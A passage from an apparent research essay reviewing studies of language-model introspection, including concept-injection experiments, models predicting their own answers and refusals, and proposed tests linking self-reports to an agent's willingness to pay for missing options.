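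Ackerman's second game shows how behaviour can rule out some explanations. Models answered a question, then saw it again without their answer and had to give a different one because the first had supposedly been wrong. A model that can anticipate its own answer should avoid it, but one that picks at random would also change its answer often. When its first answer really was wrong, a model picking at random would find the right one no more often than chance. A model choosing implausible answers on purpose would not favour the answer it had initially ranked second, and a model adding noise would make less certain choices. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that none of these strategies explained. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

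Someone deciding whether to let an agent buy phones may only need to know that its policy works in unfamiliar cases. But to claim that the agent explicitly knows it may be missing an option, we also need evidence about what produces its behaviour.

### What self-reports add

Asking an agent whether it may be missing an option proves little about its awareness, because "I may be missing something" is true of almost every agent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives four criteria for a report that shows awareness of an internal state. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. The model must also have represented the state internally as a state of its own, instead of just turning an impulse into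 words.

Lindsey tested such reports by altering the internal activity of Claude models. He recorded a model's activity in response to a concept, subtracted its activity in response to a neutral prompt, and added the difference while the model answered a question about whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and acknowledges he has only indirect evidence for his fourth criterion.

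In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on where they injected the concept, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of trials with usable responses, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple". Neither model reported an injection in any of the trials without one (30 with Qwen and 50 with Llama). Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying what it was.

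They also inserted the concept's name into the model's earlier reply. This improved the model's identification of the concept more than its detection of the injection, which suggests that it does the two in different ways. Hal is in a similar position when he suspects there is a phone he hasn't heard of but can't name it. The "apple" answers are also a reason not to trust an agent's account of what it is missing just because it is right that something is missing.

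The parallel has limits. Injecting a concept adds something to the model's activity, whereas an option the model has never encountered leaves no trace there to detect. The instructions also stated that half the trials would contain an injection. At some settings where Qwen seemed to detect injections genuinely, an injection also led it to report feeling as though it had hands in 29% of usable responses. It reported injected thoughts more often, but the reports about hands show how easily an intervention can produce false reports.

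Models are better at describing their own habits. In Gondil's study, they predicted their refusals with 80% (Llama 3.1 405B) to 96% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% for requests that a model refused only some of the time, and GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. An agent can be right about a habit without knowing its cause, so it might predict when it will ask a question but not recognise that an option is missing.

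Self-reports could be more useful when combined with prices. In our example, the experimenter could ask one copy of the agent how likely a new phone is and how much it would add, then find out what another copy will pay to wait. If the first copy answers 25% and 4, the second should pay 1 (25% of 4) once it can write a plan. Both the reported chance and the price should fall when the experimenter completes the list. But the copies might agree only because they have read the same instructions.

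To check whether a report depends on the model's internal state, researchers could suppress the model's representation of a phone it has information about and see whether it reports a missing option more often and pays more to wait. They would also have to suppress an irrelevant concept by the same amount. If the reports and the amount paid rose equally in both cases, the model would be detecting the disturbance rather than the loss of an option.
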